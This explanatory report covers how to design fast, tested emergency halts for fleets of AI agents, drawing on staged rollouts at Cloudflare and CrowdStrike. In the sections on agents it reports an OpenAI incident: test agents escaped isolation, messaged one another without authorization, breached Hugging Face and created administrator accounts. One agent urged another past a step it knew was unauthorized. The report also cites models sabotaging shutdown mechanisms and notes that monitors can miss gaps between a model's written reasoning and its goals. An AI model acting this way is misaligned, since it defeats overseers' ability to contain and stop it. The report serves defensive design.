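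| Kind of change | What Cloudflare has said | Can it still go everywhere at once? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's own settings | They reached 90% of servers within seconds in December 2025; the later announcement covers only internal changes | Probably |
| Data files for products that handle traffic | Teams now release them in stages | Apparently not |
| Control flags | Snapstone can stage them once a team defines them as a package | Unclear for flags that no team has added |
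| Firewall rules during an attack | In 2019 it kept an emergency route; in December 2025 it promised health checks for "data used for rapid threat response" | Not stated |
| Emergency kill switches | In November 2025 it promised to build more of them | Not stated |

A customer's settings normally affect only that customer's websites, so sending them everywhere is less risky than sending an internal change. But an unusual setting can still trigger a hidden fault in a program that many customers share. Google's outage of June 2025 began with a policy change that had blank fields.

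The control flags depend partly on people recognizing danger in advance. Cloudflare says a team can easily bring a kind of configuration into Snapstone once a risk review or experience shows it to be dangerous. But staff had used the kill switch several times without trouble before December 5, so a risk review the day before might well have rated it safe.

The most important gap for global halts is kill switches, which Cloudflare did not mention when it announced the end of Code Orange. Prince promised more global kill switches in November 2025, and one caused an outage the next month. Staging every kill switch would make Cloudflare slower to stop a misbehaving feature, but exempting them all could allow the December mistake to happen again. A short staged release might be a reasonable compromise, since each team sets its own waiting times and Cloudflare has announced no minimum.

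Cloudflare also hasn't said who may decide to skip the stages. Its break-glass procedures might cover this, but it describes them only as a way to reach tools and make repairs.

### CrowdStrike's rings and its customers' choices

CrowdStrike now releases threat data in stages it calls "rings". Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that new data goes first to the company's own computers, then to customers who have chosen early access, then to customers in general. At each ring, CrowdStrike checks for crashes, slow machines and sudden increases in false detections, and it allows a soak time before moving to the next. It did not say how long the soak time lasts.

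CrowdStrike had automated these steps by July 2025, according to its *One Year Later* (2025). Customers could set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems. CrowdStrike's technical documentation page *default_content_update_policy* lists the options. A customer can choose early access or general release for each of four categories of content. With general release, it can add a delay of one to 72 hours. It can also pause updates or pin its machines to a particular version.

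The exception is content that CrowdStrike labels "system critical", which customers can't pause. They can still delay it by up to three days or pin it. Pinned machines do not update automatically, so customers can still refuse this content.

These delays could have prevented much of the damage in July 2024. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty file, so a one-hour delay would have been too short. A two-hour delay would have been enough, assuming that withdrawing a file also cancels pending deliveries. But the fault was easy to notice that day because millions of machines crashed at once. With rings, fewer machines crash at first, so people may take longer to notice a subtler problem.

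A delay also protects a customer only if others install the update first. If every customer chose 72 hours, only CrowdStrike's own computers and those with early access would test new content for the first three days. Meyers suggested early access for test machines and a longer wait for critical ones. He acknowledged that machines that wait have less recent threat information. Attackers were trying to exploit the React flaw within hours of its disclosure, so a three-day delay could leave machines exposed to a threat like that.

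At the hearing, Representative Troy Carter asked whether CrowdStrike could override customers' choices to push out an urgent update. Meyers answered, "No, sir." CrowdStrike's review a year later did not describe an emergency route. Its technical reference, *Content Update Policies*, lists commands called "override-allow", "override-pause" and "override-revert" without explaining them. These commands act on the customer's own policies, so they appear to be tools for customers rather than a way for CrowdStrike to overrule customers' choices.

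This limit is much clearer than any Cloudflare has announced, and it makes sense for software on other people's machines, but it would be a serious weakness in a channel for halt signals. If a company sold AI agents that ran on customers' computers and sent halts through a channel like this one, customers who had paused or pinned their updates would not receive the halts, and those who had chosen a 72-hour delay would receive them three days late.

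CrowdStrike has also made its sensor better at recovering from a bad update. The sensor can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and restarting, and switch it to safe mode automatically. In July 2024, technicians often had to do that in person. The company still considers kernel access critical, though it says it will move functions out of the kernel if Microsoft provides alternatives that work at least as well.

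### Microsoft's rules for security companies

According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security software companies in its partnership program, the Microsoft Virus Initiative, must now release updates to Windows computers gradually, using rings (successive groups of computers), and monitor the results. They must also test how they would respond to an incident.

David Weston, who leads operating system security at Microsoft, said companies that can't meet the requirements can't be partners and lose access to the systems that come with the program (CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*). He said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that rings guard against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. Cloudflare's December outage was similar, because staff assumed a switch that had worked before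 would work on a different kind of rule.

Microsoft's requirement, as worded, sets no minimum time for each ring and makes no exception for emergencies. Read strictly, it would prevent a security company from sending even an urgent update to every Windows computer at once. But a company could perhaps comply with rings that last only a few minutes, which would allow a fast response while still preventing another release like CrowdStrike's in July 2024.

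Microsoft also releases updates to its security product, Defender, in stages. For the monthly updates, it suggests that customers put less valuable machines in the early rings and more valuable ones in the later rings. Cloudflare follows the same logic when it starts with free customers. That order could be dangerous for a halt, because the most valuable systems would stop last, and they may also be where a misbehaving agent can do the most harm.

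Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike reports how much later protection now arrives, so it is impossible to tell how much speed either company gave up for safety. When Cloudflare announced the end of Code Orange, it did not say how long a staged configuration change takes to reach its whole network. CrowdStrike lists the delays that customers can choose, but does not report how many choose them or how long its own rings take.

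## What is different about stopping AI agents?

An operator can cut off an AI agent in several places, and each kind of stop may leave something running. A halt can do damage even when the signal works, because the agent may be partway through a task that does harm if left half done, and other agents may depend on its work. Waiting is also more dangerous than with a web feature, because agents that haven't stopped can go on deleting files or sending money.

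### Four places to stop an agent

An agent works in a loop. A program sends a language model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns the next step, such as a command to run. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process. Many steps use tools, which are outside programs and services such as a database or an email account. An operator can stop the loop at four points.

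| Where the operator acts | What stops at once | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions | The step already under way; jobs the agent started earlier; the whole agent, if it can reach another model |
| Credentials | New logins under the agent's own identity | Access the agent already has; anything it does with somebody else's credentials |
| Gateway to tools | New requests through that gateway | Requests already delivered; connections that go around the gateway |
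| Running process | The agent's own program | Jobs on other machines; agents it has given work to; a new copy, if a schedule or another program restarts it |

An agent that loses its model can't choose a next step, but the program running it still finishes the current one. If the model's last instruction was to copy a large database, the copying continues. Agents can also leave programs on other machines. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a small program that its agents put on Hugging Face's servers, which checked for new commands every five seconds. Blocking the agents' model would have cut off new commands, but the program would have remained on the servers.

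Blocking an agent's credentials usually stops it from getting new tokens, the temporary passes that let it into other systems. Okta, which manages logins for companies, has a kill switch of this kind. An administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. Other agents that use the same server may lose access too. Tokens that the agent already holds may keep working until they expire, and in the OpenAI incident agents obtained some that were valid for a year. The agents also used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, which would have kept working after OpenAI disabled the agents' own.

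A block at the gateway works even if the agent's code is faulty or ignores instructions, because the gateway is a separate program. To end the agent's process, the operator has to know where it is running. AWS's *Stop a running session* describes a command that ends one agent session, given its ID. Stopping a fleet this way requires a complete, current list of running sessions.

Every point at which an agent can be stopped has gaps, so an operator facing a dangerous agent will probably want to use several together. The order can matter, because an agent whose credentials are revoked first can neither finish nor cancel a payment it has already started.

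Some proposals would put the switch in the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with valid authorization. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

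### When only some of the agents stop

Agents that a canary leaves running can keep doing harm, and they may find a way around a partial measure. On July 6, OpenAI brought back a server that its agents had been using to exchange messages, after a rebuild that wiped those messages. About two and a half days later, the agents had a new message board on the same server. They were looking for help with their test questions, and there is no sign that they were trying to avoid a halt. Still, unlike a faulty web server, they found a new way to communicate after the rebuild removed the old one. This is another reason to keep a canary short when the agents can communicate.

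Halting only some of the agents that share work can also cause problems. Suppose one agent orders a company's supplies, a second checks the invoices and a third pays them. If a halt reaches only the second agent, the third may wait forever or may pay unchecked invoices, depending on how the company built the system. Stopping all three or none would be safer. A canary for such a fleet should therefore consist of whole teams, since a random sample of agents would halt only part of many teams.

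Other agents may also take over a stopped agent's tasks. That is useful if the agent was faulty, but if it misbehaved because of a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the next agent to open the document may misbehave too.

One agent can restart another that has stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognized its next step was unauthorized. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent did. A halt that is only a message asking agents to stop could fail in the same way. Blocking the agents from outside avoids this because it doesn't depend on what they decide.

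### Stopping in the middle of a task

Databases partly solve the problem of half-finished work. A program can group several changes into a transaction, and if it stops before the end, the database undoes them all. But an agent's task often involves systems that share no transaction, such as a bank, an accounting program and an email account. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $20,000, and the halt arrives before it marks the invoice as paid. When the agent resumes, or another takes over, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and may pay it again.

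A canary could easily miss this. If each agent makes a payment every ten minutes and takes three seconds to record it, about 0.5% of the agents are between the two steps at any moment. Halting 5,000 agents would leave about 25 payments unrecorded, but a canary of 50 would have only a 22% chance of including an agent between the two steps. The damage here is tolerable, since somebody can check 25 payments by hand. It would be much worse if the agents were moving patients' records between hospitals.

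MuleSoft, a Salesforce-owned company that connects businesses' software, lets operators choose between a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts the agent off immediately. A soft stop would have prevented the double payment, but it is the wrong choice when the work in progress is causing the harm, such as when an agent is halfway through deleting a customer's files.

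Neither kind undoes what the agent has already done. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls a kill switch an emergency brake, "not a rewind button". She says it may prevent further actions without reversing messages already sent or transactions already started.

### When an agent can't tell whether to stop

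An agent that fails open keeps working when it can't reach its kill switch, even if it is dangerous. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests four controls, including an external off switch and a spending limit, and recommends that they fail closed.

He also recommends storing the controls' state in Redis, a fast shared database, so a Redis outage could stop the whole fleet. That risk is reasonable for agents that can delete data or spend money, but probably too high for agents that only summarize documents.

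A kill switch can also fail open because of a small mistake in its settings. MuleSoft's product lets an operator list the agents to block, and it compares each name character by character. If the operator mistyped a name, that agent would keep running without causing a crash or an alarm, and the operator might not notice unless somebody checked that it had stopped.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

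In the OpenAI incident, most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The first unauthorized messages between agents dated from May 12, during earlier training, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected server offline. Cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC the agents reached the internet again.

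The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By then they had been back on the internet for 11.5 days, and 22 days had passed since staff decided to let the test continue.

Responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that delay, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. A four-minute canary would have lengthened the delay by only about 1%.

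The first stop was also incomplete. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test by July 20 and reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the main model itself on July 25. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI apparently had to find some of its models before it could stop them, whereas Cloudflare's fast channel could reach every server within seconds because every server was already connected to it.

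Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. One account from that afternoon still existed seven hours after responders began stopping the tests.

OpenAI then paused some of its research for much longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards to the incident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

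None of this interrupted OpenAI's products. The company would have lost some research time by stopping the test on June 27, but there was little risk of an outage like CrowdStrike's. A mistaken halt would have done so little harm that there would have been no reason to test the halt first.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to an alert system, which should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

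The new rule mainly changes what happens when nobody is sure. On June 27 the staff knew that the activity was real but judged that it didn't require a stop. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test because they could not call the alarm false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If so, an hour's delay would still have left time to pause the test before the breach.

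An hour is still far longer than a signal takes to travel. In 2019 Cloudflare's fast channel reached 99% of its machines within 2.29 seconds, and the 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm are nearly 800 times as long. If agents do $100,000 of harm a minute, they do $3 million of harm in those 30 minutes and $400,000 during a four-minute canary test. An operator with such a rule would usually gain more by deciding faster than by skipping the test. It could also try the halt on a few agents while the responders investigate, so the test adds no delay.

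OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. As a step towards this, it is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it alerts don't respond quickly. It is also building tools to find and halt tests by the type of work, agent or task, which could shorten a search like the one in July.

Automatic shutdown would remove most of the time spent deciding whether to stop, so a four-minute canary could become the longest part of the delay. It would also remove the person who can recognize a false alarm. If a fleet takes a million steps a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, there will be ten false alarms a day. A person can dismiss those, but an automatic system would stop something each time. It makes sense for OpenAI to plan milder responses to less serious alerts and limit automatic shutdown to severe ones.

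The monitor may also miss things because it relies partly on a model's written reasoning. Research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals.

### What MuleSoft and CrowdStrike sell

MuleSoft claims that its Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's whole account. It argues for narrow stops on the grounds that operators hesitate to shut everything down when the evidence is unclear. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* similarly claims that the company's product halts one agent in seconds while the rest keep running. Stopping one agent needs little staging because a mistake affects only that agent and those that depend on it. But it helps only if the operator knows which agents are misbehaving.

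MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* covers less than the company's announcement. It explains how to stop an agent, but not a single request or a whole account. Detection software flags an agent, and a person reviews the record before blocking the agent. By default, the software waits an hour before repeating the same alert about an agent, so if the person misses the first one, the agent may have plenty of time to do damage.

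MuleSoft says in its announcement that a stop blocks the agent at every model proxy (a checkpoint between agents and models) at the same time. But according to the instructions, an administrator must first install the kill switch on each proxy separately, and the stop works only at proxies that have it.

MuleSoft documents a rollback in which an operator restores a blocked agent's access to its models. The company says this takes seconds and returns the agent to its exact previous state, with no manual repair of data. That may be true of the agent's own memory, but the rollback can't retrieve a payment or complete a change in another company's database. If mistaken stops really are this easy to reverse, operators can act on weaker evidence and have less reason to test each halt.

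MuleSoft's instructions don't include a staged stop or a test mode. The company advises customers to practice stopping and restoring an agent outside their live systems. This is useful, but it can't show whether the kill switch covers every live proxy.

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026. In the press release quoted by Slashdot, the company describes ending an agent where it runs, preventing it from restarting and cutting off its network access. *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the launch version only blocks the agent's access to its models. CrowdStrike plans to add the ability to end agents on customers' computers but has given no date. CrowdStrike's own summary of the announcement (2026) is closer to the EconoTimes account. In it, the company promises quick control over model access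 and a foundation for wider containment.

*CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026, CNBC) reports that a person has to decide to cut an agent off and, later, to restore its access, so CrowdStrike's product also has a rollback. EconoTimes mentions no staged stop or test mode, and it is unclear whether CrowdStrike offers either.

CrowdStrike's plan to end AI agents on computers that already run its Falcon sensor is riskier than the current method of blocking them at a gateway. A gateway block doesn't touch the agent's computer, so a faulty one is unlikely to crash it. A fault in the Falcon sensor crashed millions of computers in 2024. CrowdStrike now sends the sensor's threat data in stages, but it hasn't said whether it would also stage orders to end an agent.

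Administrators can stop AI agents by blocking their credentials. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* recommends that they first run the blocking policy in "report-only mode", which shows its likely impact without enforcing it. This could reveal that a policy meant for 50 agents would block 5,000, but not what happens to an agent that loses access halfway through a payment.

### Containment and kill switches

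Containment means limiting in advance what agents can reach, so that they can do little harm before anyone notices. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) argues that companies should rely on containment and calls the kill switch "dead". Subin reports the further objection that an emergency stop is far too complicated to build across many systems, data centers and models.

The OpenAI incident strongly supports the sceptics. A perfect switch would have done nothing in the days before anyone decided to use it, and by July 19 the agents had already taken Hugging Face's data. But OpenAI was also relying on containment to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and they got past both barriers. A company with only containment would then have had no way to stop them.

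Containment and stopping also complement each other. Tighter limits reduce the harm agents can do each minute, which can leave enough time to halt them in stages.

### Businesses that depend on agents

A halt also stops useful work. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and says organizations need a plan for one. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that such disruption can affect customers who have done nothing wrong, and it makes little difference to them whether the halt was faulty or correct.

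ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal processes, wants operators to stop agents with a graduated response that depends on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports (Anthony 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). For example, an operator might revoke an agent's permission to make payments but let it keep answering questions.

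This is sensible if the operator has already worked out the details. Otherwise, somebody has to find out what each agent does while the damage continues. The agents that a business depends on most will often have the widest access too, so they are the most expensive to stop and the most dangerous to leave running. The business needs a substitute for those agents, such as staff who can do the work by hand for a few days.

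### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

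The requirement doesn't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products.

Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and no method for testing one. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with this part of the Act, so they would have to check that the stop works, but they can choose how. Neither article mentions staged halts or fleets.

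Reaching a "safe state" may be the most demanding part for agents. A provider that only cuts off the model could leave a task half finished, which may not be safe. Bringing each agent to a safe point first could take longer. The Act leaves that choice to the provider, in proportion to the risk.

Many agents fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which would probably have covered OpenAI's tests. An agent that pays invoices or writes software is not normally high-risk, so Article 14 would not require it to have a stop button.

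## Which designs make a stop both fast and tested?

AI laws give operators little help in designing a stop. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again. The most useful step for operators is to separate testing from sending, so that they can test a halt slowly, long before they need it, and still send it to the whole fleet within seconds.

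### Minimal messages and regular drills

An operator can install an agent and the code that stops it together, releasing both in stages over several days. No new version should move past the canary stage until the operator has seen it stop cleanly. In an emergency, the operator sends only a short message that activates the stop code already on each machine.

That message should have the same format every time. It needs little more than the number of a group the operator defined in advance, a digital signature, and a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old halt. Staff then don't have to write a rule under pressure. A channel as fast as Cloudflare's Quicksilver would deliver the message to 99% of machines within 2.3 seconds.

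The signature matters because agents can obey impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave up its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of how agents respond to shutdown requests, uses short messages that avoid this problem. The simplest message tells the agent to stop now and says that the agent can verify the operator's signature.

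Agents can also refuse to stop. In experiments that Perez cites, some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even when researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Sending a stop message to the model is useful for testing it, but the program around the agent, or a gateway outside it, should check the signature and carry out the stop.

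In a drill, the operator sends the real halt message through the real channel to a small group of agents doing real work. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 agents and the operator pauses a different 1% for five minutes each working day. The drills would reach every agent in 20 weeks, and each would use up 83 of the fleet's 2.4 million daily agent-hours (one agent-hour is one agent running for an hour). Regular drills would also expose neglect, such as an expired signing key or a new team of agents that nobody connected to the channel.

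A drill has to check that the work stopped, not just that the agent reported stopping. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the programs that run agents, describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change.

The same study recommends testing the stop in every phase of an agent's work, including while a tool is running, while a request awaits approval and while the agent waits to retry. It repeats two of these tests thirty times to catch races, faults that depend on which of two events happens first. One of its stop tests failed once in ten runs, and nobody found out why. Thirty repeats have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in ten, but only a 26% chance if it occurs one time in a hundred. In a fleet of 100,000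 agents, the rarer fault could leave up to 1,000 running.

Drills should include broken signals too. In Hemingway's simplest example of a kill switch, a missing setting leaves the agent running. A drill that sends only correct signals would never reveal this.

The main objection is that an untried combination can still fail, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025 when it was first used on a particular type of rule. Five kinds of agent, six phases of work and ten tools already make 300 combinations. Ordinary drills would test the common ones many times and might never reach the rare ones. An operator can deliberately set up rare combinations, but only those it has thought of.

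Reducing the number of combinations that matter therefore helps. A gateway that refuses every request from a group does the same thing whatever each agent was doing. The agents may react differently to the refusal, but they can't act through that gateway while the operator finds out how they react. The gateway doesn't remove the faults that appear only when the whole fleet stops together. An occasional drill on an entire region would come closer to testing for those.

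### Three waves in sixty seconds

An operator that wants a last check during the emergency can use very short stages. Suppose it stops 1% of 100,000 agents at once, reaches 10% after 20 seconds and stops the rest after 60. For the first 20 seconds 99,000 agents are still running, and for the next 40 seconds 90,000 are. That adds up to 1,550 agent-hours of running after the operator sends the halt, compared with at most 64 if all the agents stopped within 2.3 seconds.

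The stages let each agent run about 54 seconds longer on average. At $100,000 of harm a minute, as in the earlier example, that costs about $89,000. With the same 1% chance of a faulty halt and $50 million in possible damage, the stages are worthwhile if they prevent more than about 18% of that damage. Whether they can depends on what the operator notices in the first 20 seconds.

Ordinary monitoring is too slow to catch a failure in the first wave of a 60-second halt. An alarm that takes about three minutes, as in Cloudflare's outages, would go off after the halt was complete.

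The operator needs a check designed for halts. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their condition, includes most of what such a check requires. Each agent regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. The operator can tell a clean stop from a crash because the server marks them differently. An agent that shuts down cleanly sends a final message, and the server marks it as offline. If an agent goes silent without that message, the server marks it as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals, which allows for one lost heartbeat.

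The server can detect a crash within 20 seconds only if each agent sends a heartbeat at least every eight seconds. If the operator needs ten of those seconds to react, each agent must send one every four seconds, or 25,000 a second across the fleet. Under the protocol, the server stops monitoring any agent that announces its own shutdown, so a misbehaving agent could announce one and keep running. It would be safer for the machine that runs the agent to confirm the stop.

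This check could reveal within 20 seconds that machines had crashed, agents had ignored the signal, or the halt had reached the wrong group. It would miss slower damage, such as an agent repeating a payment the next day.

Nobody can investigate a warning in 20 seconds, so software has to decide whether to send the next wave. The operator must choose in advance what the software does if the results are unclear. For a halt, continuing the rollout will usually be better unless there are clear signs of serious damage, because the harm from the agents is known and the fault is only suspected.

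The first wave should include agents already known to be doing harm, along with a few of every other type. If 1,000 agents are causing nearly all the damage and the operator can identify them, stopping them first greatly reduces the harm done during the rest of the delay. But if the misbehavior is spreading from agent to agent, even a 60-second delay may be too long.

### Pause everything, then terminate in stages

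The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories for machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop brakes each joint of a robot arm as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its planned path, while a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. wenglor's *Stop Category* describes category 2 as unsuitable for emergencies and only for changing a machine's operating mode. For escalators, Perez describes a non-emergency "glide stop" that brings the escalator to rest within five feet.

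Schneider Electric describes a category 0 stop as one that removes power from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. An AI agent's tools are its equivalent of actuators. An operator can block them all at a gateway while leaving the agent's program and memory intact. This is as abrupt as a category 0 stop and can interrupt a task halfway, but it preserves the record of what the agent was doing. Asking an agent to wait while it keeps all its access is closer to category 2, because nothing prevents it from starting again.

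This suggests a halt in two steps. The operator first blocks the whole fleet's tools within seconds, then terminates the agents in stages over the following hours. The operator can let one type of agent finish or undo its work, check the result, and move on to the next. Blocked agents can do little further harm, so the operator can use longer soak times with less risk. Termination also deserves more testing than a pause, because it may destroy information needed for repairs.

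A pause can still be dangerous if an agent is keeping something under control. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. Pausing an agent that manages a building's cooling could cause a milder version of the problem. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that, if the service must continue, a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. In an emergency, that is possible only if the operator already has a replacement ready.

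The pause functions in common agent software are not reliable enough for a global halt. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the agent's work, and an action on a parallel branch still went ahead. If that action was sending an email, rejecting it afterwards could not undo it.

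When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, the fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It may be rarer in everyday use, because models working on more natural tasks made their changes one at a time. But malicious instructions could reliably trigger it, and such instructions may be the reason an operator is halting the fleet.

Khan's solution is a separate program, SoundGate, that every outside action must pass through. It holds all actions during a pause and discards them if the operator rejects them. It blocked every violation he had measured, added about one millisecond to each change, and handled about 12,000 requests a second while keeping a permanent record. If 100,000 agents each made one change every ten seconds, they would make 10,000 requests a second, which is close to the limit of a single copy. SoundGate does not protect anything an agent can reach by another route.

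The operator must also decide what happens if the pause lasts longer than expected. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause with an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes. Resuming automatically may be sensible during a brief recheck of one request, but in an emergency it could restart a dangerous fleet before the investigation is finished. Paused agents should stay blocked until someone with the authority to release them does so.

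### Restarting in stages

After an instant stop, the operator can test carefully during the restart, which it had no time to do earlier. Anthropic did this with the two models it withdrew in June 2026. According to Perez, the company trained a classifier to block the method people had used to bypass the models' safeguards, and restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1.

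A staged restart tests whether the original problem is gone and whether the halt left damage behind. Khan found that in two of the six frameworks, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, a resumed agent could repeat work from before the pause. An operator that resumes ten agents and finds ten duplicate payments can fix the problem before resuming the other 99,990. SoundGate prevents such duplicates by recognizing requests it has already let through.

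If 100,000 agents restart at an even pace over an hour, the operator loses 50,000 agent-hours of work, more than thirty times the 1,550 agent-hours for which agents kept running in the 60-second halt. A mistaken halt can therefore lose a lot of work even if it breaks nothing. The operator can reduce the loss by restarting a few agents of every type first, then giving priority to those with the most valuable work.

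The restart must also be slow enough to avoid overloading the systems that the agents share, as happened at Google in June 2025. After an outage that October, AWS said it would regularly test how its servers recover their leases and would limit new work to another overloaded system based on the length of that system's queue.

### Narrow stops and local limits

A halt for a small group, like one for a single agent, needs little staging. The operator can define groups in advance by team, customer, task or type of tool. The operator could first stop the smallest group that seems to contain the problem, and the halt could widen automatically if the harm continues for another 30 seconds.

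Narrow stops depend on good records. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that if the record of an agent's tasks is incomplete, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated work. An agent may also have saved instructions that other agents will follow. If an agent works for two clients and one withdraws its permission, terminating the agent would disrupt the other client's work. For this case, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a method that stops everything that depends on the withdrawn permission and lets other work continue only if the second client's permission is enough by itself.

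Some stops need no signal. Hemingway tells of a system with four research agents, two of which messaged each other in a loop for eleven days. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. A broadcast would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. In Hemingway's own simulation, an agent in an endless loop makes five paid calls a second, and a limit of 50 steps stops it after ten seconds.

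*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends similar limits on credentials. It says time limits are poorly suited to agents that work very quickly, and suggests allowing a fixed number of operations instead. The agent then has to stop even if nobody has revoked its access. This works better for spending than for deleting files, because a single deletion can do all the damage.

An automatic rule can also react to what an agent does. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered attacking agents fake credentials and cut off any agent that used one. Three agents used the fake credentials 39 to 59 seconds after the gateway offered them and lost access at once, while the others kept theirs. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found a fake one, used it instead and lost access too. The mistake affected only that agent because each agent had its own identity.

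Local rules can still cause a global halt if every agent has the same rule and meets the same condition. For example, a sudden rise in the price of a cloud service could push thousands of agents over their spending limits within minutes. Facebook's sites all withdrew themselves from the internet in 2021 because they, too, shared a rule and met the same condition. Giving different groups of agents slightly different limits would spread the stops out over time.

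### Leases

An agent with a lease stops unless the operator renews it. If each lease lasts five minutes, the operator can stop the whole fleet within five minutes by not renewing any of them. The operator doesn't need to broadcast a stop signal or even know where every agent is, which would have been useful to OpenAI in July 2026. The lease has to control something the agent needs, such as its access to tools, because a misbehaving agent could ignore a reminder to stop.

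Suppose a million agents must each renew at least every 300 seconds. If they wait until the last moment, the renewal service must handle about 3,333 renewals a second, and even a brief failure stops some of them. If they renew every 150 seconds, the service must handle about 6,667 renewals a second, but a failure shorter than 150 seconds stops none of them. Either way, a failure longer than 300 seconds stops all million agents.

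When the service comes back, all of those agents will request new leases at the same time. A similar rush kept AWS's lease system from recovering in October 2025. An operator should therefore practice recovering from a renewal failure as well as refusing renewals on purpose.

A five-minute lease is also a slow way to stop agents that are doing serious harm. If 100,000 agents renew at evenly spread times and always at the last moment, they run for another 4,167 agent-hours after the operator stops renewing, far more than the 1,550 in the 60-second halt. Leases make more sense as a backup. If a broadcast stops 99% of the agents within seconds, the other 1,000 run for at most another 83 agent-hours before their leases expire.

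*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a faster system for agents that create other agents. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and each child must include a recent one whenever it logs in to a service. The service checks the signature and the time without contacting a central server. If the operator shuts down the parent, all its descendants lose access within about 40 seconds, whereas the usual temporary credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the expected time.

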